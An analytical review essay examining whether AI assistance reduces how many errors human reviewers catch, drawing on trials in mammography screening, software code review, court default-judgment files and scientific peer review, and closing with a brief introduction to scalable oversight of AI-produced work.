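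Norwegian data show that such a loss would be hard to see. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI with the same ten-point scale to past mammograms that two radiologists had read without it. Of the 949 cancers the radiologists had found, 26 had scores from 1 to 7, which MASAI classed as low risk. Another 109 interval cancers had scores in this range, although many of them were probably invisible at screening. So two radiologists reading without AI found only 19% of the cancers in this range.

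If radiologists had found none of those 26, their detection rate would have fallen by less than 3%, or about seven cancers in MASAI's control group. A loss of seven would be smaller than the uncertainty around the 29% gain in detection, and it could also go unnoticed in a comparison of 82 interval cancers with 93. MASAI's results are therefore compatible with radiologists having kept all of their ability to find low-scored cancers or lost all of it.

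Switching to one reader would probably lead to fewer missed cancers than that. Of the 69 Norwegian cancers found at screening with scores below 10, 21 were picked out by only one of the two radiologists. A single reader would have missed about half of those 21, or roughly 1% of all cancers found.

PRAIM provides weak evidence that radiologists using AI may have missed some cancers. Among women whose mammograms the AI tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). The numbers are so small that chance could almost explain the gap, and the radiologists' choice of software could have contributed. Radiologists also recalled about the same share of these women in both groups (1.2% and 1.1%), which doesn't fit well with the idea that they were accepting the AI's normal tags without checking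 carefully.

Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, said in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is running the same AI on the control group's mammograms. The team can then compare how many cancers with low AI scores radiologists found in each group, which provides the unassisted baseline that the overall results lack. The comparison will still mix the effect of seeing a low score with the effect of having one reader instead of two. Separating them would take a third group in which one radiologist reads without seeing the score.

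Women who go for screening might reply that they don't care whether a radiologist or the AI finds a cancer, because what matters to them is how well the two work together. In MASAI, the combination passed the test on interval cancers with almost no increase in false alarms (772, compared with 765 in the control group).

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, describes the trial in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) as a new way of organising radiologists' work. It makes sense to judge such a change by its total results. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that detection in PRAIM would still have been 16.7% above the control group's if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal.

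But the total stays good only while the AI performs as it did in the trial. In the Norwegian data, 7% of the cancers found at screening scored below 10. If a new mammography machine or a software update raised that to 30%, about four times as many of these cancers would go to a single radiologist who had been told not to expect one. When 12 British sites ran Google's mammography AI on current cases, without letting it affect care, the scores had shifted so much that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. A screening programme can spot a change in the scores within weeks, but the interval cancers would take years to appear.

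## Code review with and without AI comments

A code reviewer comments on particular lines of a colleague's change, then approves it or asks for corrections. Missed bugs are hard to count because software has no equivalent of the cancer registries that breast screening programmes use. Users may work around a bug for years without reporting it.

Even after someone fixes a bug, it can be hard to tell which change introduced it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a standard method that finds the change that last touched the faulty lines. A language model then checked the 1,168 strongest matches to see whether the earlier change had really caused the bug. Only 736 passed, partly because the last person to touch a line may only have tidied it. Most issues that reviewers raise are also about how easy the code will be to maintain, rather than bugs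 (77% in an earlier study by Mäntylä and Lassenius). Duplicated code or a misleading comment seldom causes a failure that anyone could trace back to a review.

Planting the flaws avoids both problems, and one experiment has done this with professional developers, with and without AI comments.

### 29 developers and 48 planted issues

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience to review small programs, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a maze generator. Each program had a Java and a Python version, between 75 and 528 lines long. The researchers planted 48 issues across the 12 versions, including logic bugs, duplicated code and comments that didn't match the code. They left out anything too obvious, such as a bug that crashes the program.

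Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition. In the first, the developer worked without AI. In the second, the developer started from a review that ChatGPT had written using GPT-4, and could edit it, add to it or delete parts of it. In the third, the developer started from a review that listed every planted issue, which represents a future AI reviewer that never misses anything important. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers it came from an automatic tool. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition, with the same mix of programs in each.

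| | No AI | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues reported (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Distinct lines commented on, all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Reviewer's confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews identified, on average, 42% of the planted issues. Developers who started from those reviews finished with a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked without AI. One bug ChatGPT missed was in a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

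The developers with ChatGPT's review reported more issues in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted issues averaged 2.2. The other issues ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6, slightly below the 1.8 for other issues developers found without AI. The two raters often differed by a point (weighted kappa was only 0.32), though they rarely gave opposite ratings.

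The AI comments also did not save time. Reviews took somewhat longer with either kind, although the differences could be due to chance. Tufano and colleagues suggest that reading a comment, understanding it and checking it against the code takes about as long as the searching it replaces.

### What the reviewers found for themselves

These figures allow a rough estimate of h, the share of AI-missed flaws that a reviewer finds. If the developers kept every correct comment in ChatGPT's review, they got 42% of the planted issues from it and found another 8% themselves, for a total of 50%. ChatGPT had missed 58% of the issues, so h would be 8/58, or about 14%.

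The developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised. If they kept the same share of the planted issues it raised, they must have found more on their own, and h rises to about 22%. Both estimates mix an average (42%) with a median (50%), so the true figure could be quite different.

Judging whether the AI lowered h requires knowing what share of the issues ChatGPT missed were found by developers working without AI, which Tufano and colleagues don't report. But the two groups' totals were equal, so if the developers with ChatGPT's review found more of the issues it contained, they must have found fewer of the others. They very probably did find more of the issues it contained, since they kept roughly nine in ten of them. If unassisted developers found 60% of those, for example, they must have found about 43% of the issues ChatGPT missed, two or three times the assisted rate.

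If ChatGPT listed only issues that nearly everyone finds anyway, there would be no loss. That seems unlikely, but the published figures don't rule it out. The experiment is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of ChatGPT's review runs from halving the odds of finding a planted issue to doubling them. If unassisted developers find 50% of the planted issues, assisted developers could find anywhere from about 33% to 66%. Even that range may be too narrow, because the researchers' statistical model has no term for the individual reviewer.

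The lines that developers commented on are further evidence that the AI narrowed their search. A typical review covered about as many lines with ChatGPT's review as without it. But the 24 reviews with it covered 371 distinct lines in total, and the 24 without it covered 484, because developers with the AI kept commenting on the same lines as each other. In the Java number converter, three developers without AI raised eight issues on lines that only one of them mentioned, while three developers with ChatGPT's review raised three. A team that assigns two reviewers to an important change may therefore gain less from the second if both start from the same AI comments.

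In the third condition, developers who received the complete list kept all four planted issues in an average program and added 5.6 of their own. Developers without AI reported 7.7 issues, of which roughly two were planted, so they found about 5.7 others. An AI review therefore doesn't always stop people from looking further, at least when it is short and correct. ChatGPT's reviews listed more than twice as many issues, and checking them may have used up the developers' patience. Some of the issues that developers would have added were also on ChatGPT's list.

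Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers see the AI's comments only after finishing their own search, but developers may not like that. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), ten engineers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried two versions of an AI assistant on real changes. One version presented its review at the start, and the other only responded to questions, partly because its designers worried that highlighted lines would distract people from the rest of the code. The engineers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, which are also the hardest to search well independently. The experiment recorded the engineers' preferences but not which errors they caught.

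A current model would probably list many more of the planted issues than GPT-4's 42%, so reviewers who used it might well find more issues in total than unassisted reviewers. It is unclear whether they would still find so few of the issues it missed. Tufano and colleagues asked for replications, but nobody seems to have published one with a current model. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how reviewers see AI-written code, lists controlled studies of automation bias among reviewers as future work.

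### Two experiments that measured attention and time

Newer experiments have looked at how AI affects reviewers, but they haven't counted the flaws reviewers miss. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool, giving its name and the prompt it had supposedly received. In fact, people had written all of the code before ChatGPT existed. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

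The label made participants look at the code for longer, adding about 5 seconds to the 15 they spent on one six-line passage and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage. It made hardly any difference on very short passages. The length of the eye's jumps between resting points did not change. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so participants apparently read labelled code for longer but no more closely, even though many said they had been more thorough. Fourteen participants used the prompt to understand or check the code, which may account for some of the extra time.

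The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues deliberately didn't score who found them, and told participants they wouldn't. Looking longer may well help, since an earlier eye-tracking study found that people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. But a label on AI-written code gives readers a reason to be suspicious, whereas an AI reviewer's comments suggest that something has already checked the code.

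Meta has run larger experiments during ordinary work. Its tool, MetaMateCR, reads a human reviewer's comment and writes a patch, a small code edit meant to fix the problem. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials from late 2024 that compared reviews with and without these patches. In the first trial, reviewers could see the patches. Changes spent 5.5% longer in review, including time waiting for a reviewer, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at the changes. (The paper's text gives 5.5% for both, but its table of results gives 6.7% for the second.) Engineers said they felt obliged to check each patch before approving the change.

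Meta then collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to. In the second trial, time in review rose by 0.4% and looking time by 1.2%, but both increases could easily be due to chance. Authors used about as many patches as before.

Maddila and colleagues call these safety trials, but all three safety measures were times. The extra minutes in the first trial may have been worthwhile if reviewers were catching bad patches. Collapsing the patches removed the delay and presumably much of the checking. Authors saw only patches that had passed automatic tests or been approved by a reviewer, which offers some protection, but tests don't catch everything. Google, by contrast, asks reviewers to approve such fixes before the author sees them. Counting faulty patches in the finished code would have shown which company's approach is safer, but neither trial did this.

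### AI reviewers on their own

The evidence is much better on how many bugs AI reviewers catch without a person. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,800 code changes that each introduced a known bug. Of these, 1,000 come from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private repositories at one company. In half of the open-source changes, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half the bug got past review and was found later. The AI reviews each change without being told that it contains a bug, and three language models judge whether any of its comments identify the bug.

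The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the open-source bugs within its first five comments. Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier, caught 47.7%, and newer models have come out since. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is a strong argument for using an AI reviewer, because it suggests that an AI could flag many of the bugs that now reach users.

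The benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the judges checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The other comments could be nitpicks or mistakes, or they could point out real bugs that nobody had noticed.

The AI systems' performance fell by up to 25.5% on the company's private code. One reason is that only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the code behaves when it runs. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code in training, but they can't have seen the private code. Across the open-source projects, the AI systems did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of files. People also find those changes hard to review, so reviewers can't expect the bugs the AI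 misses to be easy to catch.

Yang and colleagues also estimate that people and AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. They calculated both figures from their benchmark, without observing anyone review code. The figure for people alone is 50% because they built the benchmark from 500 open-source bugs that reviewers had caught and 500 that reviewers had missed. The AI caught 64.2% of the missed bugs, and adding those to the 500 that people had caught gives 82.1% of the total.

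That calculation assumes that people who use the AI will still find every bug they would have found without it. Suppose instead that they accept all of its correct comments but find only 14% of the bugs it misses in the first group, roughly the rate in the GPT-4 experiment. The combined rate would then be about 73%, hardly more than the AI's rate alone. Almost all of the benefit of human review therefore depends on what share of the AI's missed bugs people still find when they use it, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

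Results for security flaws are similar. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested three models on vulnerabilities that outside researchers, hired testers and engineers had found in Airbnb's own code. GPT-5.5 did best when the models were shown the 40 code changes that had introduced a vulnerability, finding 57% of them (95% confidence interval 42% to 72%). Sonnet 4.6 did best when the models searched the codebase as it stood just before each of 49 fixes, finding 69%. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri had improved the instructions for the first test by studying earlier failures, and they warn that such tuning can inflate a score.

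Airbnb's method could also be used to test people. Any company that records its security fixes has a list of flaws that certainly existed in its code. It could give the changes that introduced those flaws to engineers who haven't seen them, some with AI comments and some without. The list would leave out undiscovered flaws, but the errors on it would be natural.

### How developers rate their own reviews

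Developers mostly think AI helps. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, published in November 2026, includes a survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company. Among those asked about using AI for review, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Yet 54% said the AI's comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI.

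These answers don't contradict one another, since a tool can improve a review and still miss a lot. But they are weak evidence about catch rates, because reviewers know which bugs they caught and seldom learn which ones they missed. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers' confidence had almost no relation to how much they missed. Those who reported nearly every planted issue rated their confidence at 3.8 out of 5, while those who missed half rated theirs at 3.5 without AI and 3.7 with ChatGPT's review. The survey also had a response rate of about 9%, and developers with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer.

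The survey is more informative about how people work. Of those who had seen AI comments on changes they were reviewing, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid, and 57% had used them to understand the change or guide their attention. Checking the comments protects against false alarms, but using them as a guide seems to have narrowed the search in the 2024 experiment.

AI-written code is also making review harder. When developers were asked how review had changed since AI-assisted coding began, 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Many also reported larger code changes and more pressure to review quickly. If a company starts using AI to write and review code at about the same time, its reviewers could therefore miss more bugs for reasons unrelated to the review tool. Only comparing reviewers with and without the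 tool during the same months can separate the tool's effect from that of AI-written code.

### Accepted comments, fast merges and later fixes

Companies without a list of flaws usually judge a review tool by figures their software already records. One of the most common is the share of AI comments that developers act on. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

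An acceptance rate is closer to precision than to a catch rate, because it counts only the comments the tool made. A tool that finds one bug in ten and makes no other comments could score 100%. The developers who worked from ChatGPT's reviews kept 89% of the issues it raised, though it had missed more than half of the planted issues. A low rate is just as hard to interpret. Zhong and colleagues found that at least 85% of conversations an AI agent started ended after its first comment, so many correct suggestions may have gone unread. Accepted suggestions can also be bad. Those from AI agents increased code size and complexity more than those from people did.

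Cycle time, the measure behind Atlassian's figures for RovoDev, can increase when review improves. Reviews at Meta slowed down because engineers were checking more. In the 2024 experiment, the condition with the complete list of issues had the longest median time of the three, but also by far the highest catch rate.

The number of human comments is no better as a measure. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, human comments per thousand lines on AI-written changes in open-source AI projects had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level. Neglect of AI-written code can't fully explain this drop, because comments on changes with no sign of AI had fallen almost as far, to 46%. The share of those changes that received a human review stayed at around 80%.

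Later fixes and reverts at least involve real faults, but many other things affect how often they happen. He et al., who studied the company that told its engineers to double their output, checked how often engineers followed one of their changes with a bug fix within a week. Bug fixes followed AI-written changes 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes. But new features also followed AI-written changes 4.8 points more often, which bugs can't explain. The engineers were apparently just busier, and the remaining difference of about half a point could easily be due to chance. Without the comparison with new features, the extra bug fixes would have looked like evidence that reviewers were letting more bugs through.

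Reverts are also too rare to reveal a moderate loss of vigilance. Suppose one change in ten contains a bug and reviewers' catch rate falls from 60% to 40%. The share of changes with an escaped bug then rises from 4% to 6%. If one escaped bug in five leads to a revert, and engineers revert another 2% of changes for unrelated reasons, the revert rate rises from 2.8% to 3.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company would need about 28,500 changes from before adopting the AI review tool and as many from after, and everything else would have to stay the same. If the company also began using AI to find bugs in released code, engineers would find more of them and revert more changes, even if reviewers missed no more bugs than before.

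## Review of court files and scientific papers

When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, a US court can order payment without a trial, which is called a default judgment. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases, so the court attorney who checks the creditor's papers is often the only person looking for mistakes. The attorneys check more than a dozen legal requirements in about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports a Stanford-led experiment that measured how fast people did this work with an AI and how many defects they found.

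The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. A case can fall into more than one of these groups. The court had rejected none of the requests in a random sample of 92, although six had defects of the most serious kind.

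Next, 66 law students took an 80-minute training session and reviewed 12 cases each, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Some worked alone. Others had the Default Assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge whether a case met each of seven requirements. It quoted the lines of the file behind each answer and linked to the page. The analysis covers 204 file reviews with the assistant and 204 without. (Twelve cases each would come to 792 reviews, and the researchers don't explain the difference.)

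Students with the assistant spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, or about 37 seconds instead of 49. They judged 93.7% of requirements correctly, compared with 88.4% for students without it.

### Where the gain in accuracy came from

The researchers also published precision and recall (the catch rate) for each requirement. Readers can use those figures to work out how many defects each group caught and how many sound items it wrongly rejected.

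| Requirement | Defects | Caught, without and with AI | False alarms, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29, 31 | 42, 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13, 12 | 25, 9 |
| Request matches the complaint | 18 | 11, 17 | 13, 18 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11, 12 | 26, 9 |
| Ownership of the debt | 6 | 3, 3 | 22, 11 |
| Debtor's agreement | 0 | none to catch | 10, 4 |
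| Sworn declaration | 0 | none to catch | 7, 3 |
| All | 89 | 67, 75 | 145, 77 |

Students with the assistant made 76 fewer mistakes, with 68 fewer false alarms and only eight fewer missed defects, so about nine tenths of the gain in accuracy came from approving more files without defects. This helps because wrongly rejecting a file makes extra work for the court and the creditor. But when a reviewer misses a defect, someone can lose wages over a debt the creditor never proved, and a single accuracy figure gives both kinds of mistake equal weight.

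Accuracy was also a poor measure of where the assistant helped people find defects. For the requirement that the request match the complaint, the catch rate rose from 0.61 to 0.94, the largest gain in the table, but accuracy barely changed because students also raised five more false alarms. For the debtor's address, accuracy rose by seven points while the catch rate fell from 0.68 to 0.63.

That fall amounts to one defect out of 19, which is almost no evidence about whether the assistant made people worse. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 35 points to a gain of about 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real ten-point fall, the researchers would have needed about 360 address defects in each group. At the defect rate in this test, that means nearly 3,900 file reviews per group instead of 204.

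The gain from 0.61 to 0.94 is better supported, but it is the most striking of five comparisons, so chance may have enlarged it. The researchers describe it as a difference of one or two cases, but the published rates imply a difference of six reviews. Several of these may have been repeat reviews of the same file, which would weaken the evidence. Even the rise in the overall catch rate, from 75% to 84%, could be due to chance, since the interval runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of about 21.

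### Did the students rely on the assistant too much?

The researchers counted how many of the assistant's wrong recommendations the assisted students overruled, and compared this with how often unassisted students judged the same items correctly. The assisted students overruled most of the wrong recommendations, but they tended to do slightly worse on those items than the unassisted students.

This comparison holds the difficulty of the items constant, but it combines defects that the assistant missed with sound items that it wrongly flagged. The assistant's accuracy figures imply roughly 100 wrong recommendations out of 1,428, and only 89 of the items contained a defect. Many of the wrong recommendations, perhaps most, were therefore false flags. Students could have been good at rejecting these and still have overlooked defects that the assistant had passed.

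The students didn't just copy the assistant. On six of the seven requirements, students working with it were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The citations probably helped. Time savings were largest for facts buried in files that average 55 pages, where checking a quoted line is much quicker than finding it. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

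### How reliable the labels were

Law students working as research assistants labelled the cases using guidelines the team had written with judges and court attorneys. They took about 14 minutes per case. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.50 for the balance owed to 0.77 for the debtor's address, so the researchers collected a third set of labels and used the majority answer.

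The annotators had disagreed about the balance in 8% of the 188 cases, or about 15 cases, which is roughly as many as the 14 balance defects in the test. The third annotator settled each dispute, but some of the 14 may rest on a vote of two to one. A few wrong labels wouldn't change the large drop in false alarms, but one or two could reverse several of the changes in the number of defects caught.

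Court staff might get different results. They have far more experience than the students, but they have less time and no standard checklist like the one both groups of students used. The unassisted students caught eight of the 11 most serious defects in the test, so the assistant had less room to improve on them than it might in court. But an attorney with four minutes might accept recommendations without opening the citations. The software also counted any requirement left unanswered after ten minutes as satisfied, which may have caused the slower, unassisted group to miss some defects.

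The students used the assistant for a single session, which was too short for them to form habits. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which could show whether staff stop checking the assistant's work after seeing it be right a few hundred times.

### Looking for errors in social science

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for assistance. At seven events in 2024, 288 researchers formed 103 teams, and each team spent up to seven hours checking a published paper in economics, political science or psychology. The organisers had already found coding errors in these papers but had not made them public. These errors occurred naturally, so the study avoids the main weakness of planted errors.

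Teams were randomly assigned to work without AI (33 teams), to use ChatGPT however they liked (35), or to be "AI-led" (35). Members of the AI-led teams could not read the paper, data or code themselves and had to work through ChatGPT. Every team tried to reproduce the paper's main numbers from its data, listed the coding errors it found and proposed further checks on the results. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims, for example because the code defined a key variable wrongly.

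| Average per team | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minutes to first major error | 111 | 130 | 153 |

AI-assisted teams were no faster than human-only teams at either task, although the times cover only teams that succeeded. AI-assisted teams also found fewer than half as many major errors as human-only teams. After adjusting for each team's event, software and experience, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that AI-assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors per team (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74).

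They also measured what share of the errors on their own list each team missed, which is closer to a catch rate. The average team, with three researchers and seven hours, missed 85%. AI-assisted teams missed about four points more than human-only teams, but the interval runs from five points fewer to 14 points more. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result for major errors, because the list also includes minor errors, and AI-assisted teams found slightly more of those, though that difference could be chance. Still, the loss looks less certain than it does from the count of major errors alone.

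A few very productive teams also influenced the averages. Human-only teams using the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than every other group, so the AI may have made less difference to teams using R, the other program.

It isn't clear why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have left some of the responsibility to ChatGPT, particularly as every participant became a co-author regardless of how well their team did. But among AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT more prompts tended to find more errors, the opposite of what one would expect if heavy use made people careless. That pattern is weak, though, and keener teams may have both sent more prompts and looked harder for errors. In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants recalled that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the measured times show no speedup.

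ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o during the experiment. Current AI agents can run a paper's code and look for faults with little help, so the 37% reproduction rate of the AI-led teams is now mainly of historical interest. The loss among AI-assisted teams is less clearly out of date. A better AI would find more errors for its team, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the team would search the rest of the code as thoroughly as before.

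The difference from the court study may be due to how the work was organised. Law students had a list of seven questions, and the assistant pointed to a line that settled each one. Research teams had to decide what might be wrong in a long program, and ChatGPT's suggestions could take longer to check than to read. The experiments also differed in the models, the participants and the time allowed, so this explanation is only plausible. It fits the broader suggestion that AI helps most when people can verify its output quickly.

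### Conference trials that didn't count errors

The largest trials of AI in peer review have taken place at machine-learning conferences, where submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial at ICLR 2025. People wrote and submitted the reviews, and about an hour later an AI system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 privately suggested improvements to some of them. The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it.

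The system looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Being selected for feedback lengthened the average review by 14 words. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised version in 89% of 100 comparisons. However, Thakkar and colleagues drew those 100 from reviewers who had adopted most of their feedback, so the 89% doesn't describe the effect on a typical review. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

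The trial did not measure how many errors reviewers caught, and there was little reason to, because the designers told the system not to suggest new points. The system might have reduced false alarms. For example, when one reviewer asked how a method performed on the Llama model, the AI pointed out that the paper had a table of such results. But it rarely made such comments, because it had to be certain of the reviewer's mistake and quote the passage that proved it. The AI should have done little harm to reviewers' own search for errors, because it appeared only after they had submitted their reviews.

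AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI gave no scores and replaced no reviewers. It finished all the reviews in under a day, for less than $1 per paper.

Every paper got an AI review, so there was no control group. The evidence about people comes from 5,834 survey responses, in which authors and committee members rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors than human ones and overemphasized minor issues.

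Such ratings can't give a catch rate, but the committee members' answers suggest that people and AI find different problems. About 47% agreed that the AI had raised a concern a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said that the AI review changed their view of the paper. The others may have considered its points carefully and decided they didn't matter, or paid it little attention.

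Biswas and colleagues did count errors in a separate test of the AI alone. Their system found 64% of 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt. They did not give the altered papers to human reviewers, with or without the AI's comments.

A trial at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, compared policies on AI use instead of testing a particular tool. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers randomly moved 1,686 papers to a policy that banned reviewers from using AI. Another 15,191 stayed under a policy that allowed some reviewers to use it to understand papers and polish text. Average scores were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the looser policy, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer.

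AI may still have made a difference to the reviews. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway. Some reviewers of papers under the looser rules were also subject to the ban, which further weakened the comparison. Scores can also stay the same while reviewers find different flaws. Kim, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they measured quality only through ratings by area chairs, the senior reviewers who oversee each paper, and suggest measuring accuracy in future.

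Accuracy would be the more interesting outcome to measure, because unassisted reviewers may catch very few errors. The ICML study cites an experiment at another machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted. Of the ICML reviewers who could use AI under the looser rules, 41% said they had used it to check technical correctness, which those rules didn't mention. Some may well have caught errors they would otherwise have missed, or trusted the AI when it wrongly found no errors, but the trial had no way to detect either.

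### Should AI write reviews?

Baumann and colleagues argued in May 2026 that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews, partly because their reviews are too alike. For 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, they compared the wording and content of reviews on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Two AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the conference's own reviews. In the study where 45 scientists judged individual criticisms, AI reviewers also repeated one another far more often than people did.

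They also found that authors could raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the research. An automatic rewrite that cost about 25 cents added an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, mostly by changing the style. This is a good reason not to let AI scores influence acceptance, but it is less relevant to error detection, because a reviewer whose scores respond to style might still notice a faulty proof.

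Another of their arguments is weaker. Human scores predicted ICLR's acceptance decisions better than AI scores did, but the people who made those decisions used the human reviews, so the comparison can't show which reviewers judged the papers better.

The trial organisers point first to the workload. Submissions to AAAI doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and the conference needed a committee of over 28,000 people. James Zou, one of the researchers behind the ICLR trial, said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI is best at finding mistakes that people can check, such as a number in a table that doesn't match the text. He considers it weaker at judging novelty and importance, and wants people to make the final decisions.

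The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Baumann and colleagues accept AI help with easily verified tasks and praise the ICLR trial as an example of proper evaluation. AAAI's organisers added AI reviews to the human ones and don't claim that AI can replace human reviewers. The two sides disagree over whether to show AI reviews to a committee before anyone has measured how they affect its judgement. The critics ask whether reviewers catch AI errors or pass them on. None of these trials can answer that question, including the ICLR trial, which didn't count errors.

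An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose three people review a paper, and each independently has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw. Together they would find 66% of flaws. Now suppose all three use the same AI, which flags 64% of flaws, and at least one reviewer passes on every correct flag. Suppose also that relying on the AI cuts each person's chance of finding a flaw it misses to 14%, which is about the lower estimate from the code-review experiment with GPT-4. Together they would then find only 36% of the flaws the AI misses, but they would report 77% of all flaws, more than before. The organisers would see better reviews, even though the committee had become much worse at finding the flaws it still needed people to find.

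Present evidence supports using AI as an extra reader, provided that people check its points and write their own reviews first. AI finds many errors that reviewers miss, and AAAI showed that it can do so cheaply. The case for letting it draft a reviewer's judgement is much weaker, because the draft would influence the reviewer's own search for errors and nobody has measured that effect at a conference.

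NeurIPS has designed its 2026 experiment to come closer to measuring whether AI-assisted reviewers catch errors. For each paper, it randomly assigns participating reviewers to work alone, with an AI they can question freely, or with an AI that guides them through more structured steps. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. Random assignment will separate the effect of assistance from the enthusiasm of people who choose to use it. But area chairs can penalise a review for missing an error only if they know the error is there, so the experiment would need some papers with known flaws to measure the share of errors reviewers catch.

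## AI help in checking work that an AI produced

In most of the experiments so far, people wrote the material and an AI helped someone check it. When an AI also writes the material, the reviewer may be judging work they couldn't have produced or can't fully understand. Scalable oversight is the attempt to solve this problem by giving people AI help to judge AI output they couldn't judge well alone. It also matters for training, because companies train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters miss a flaw, the training may reward it.

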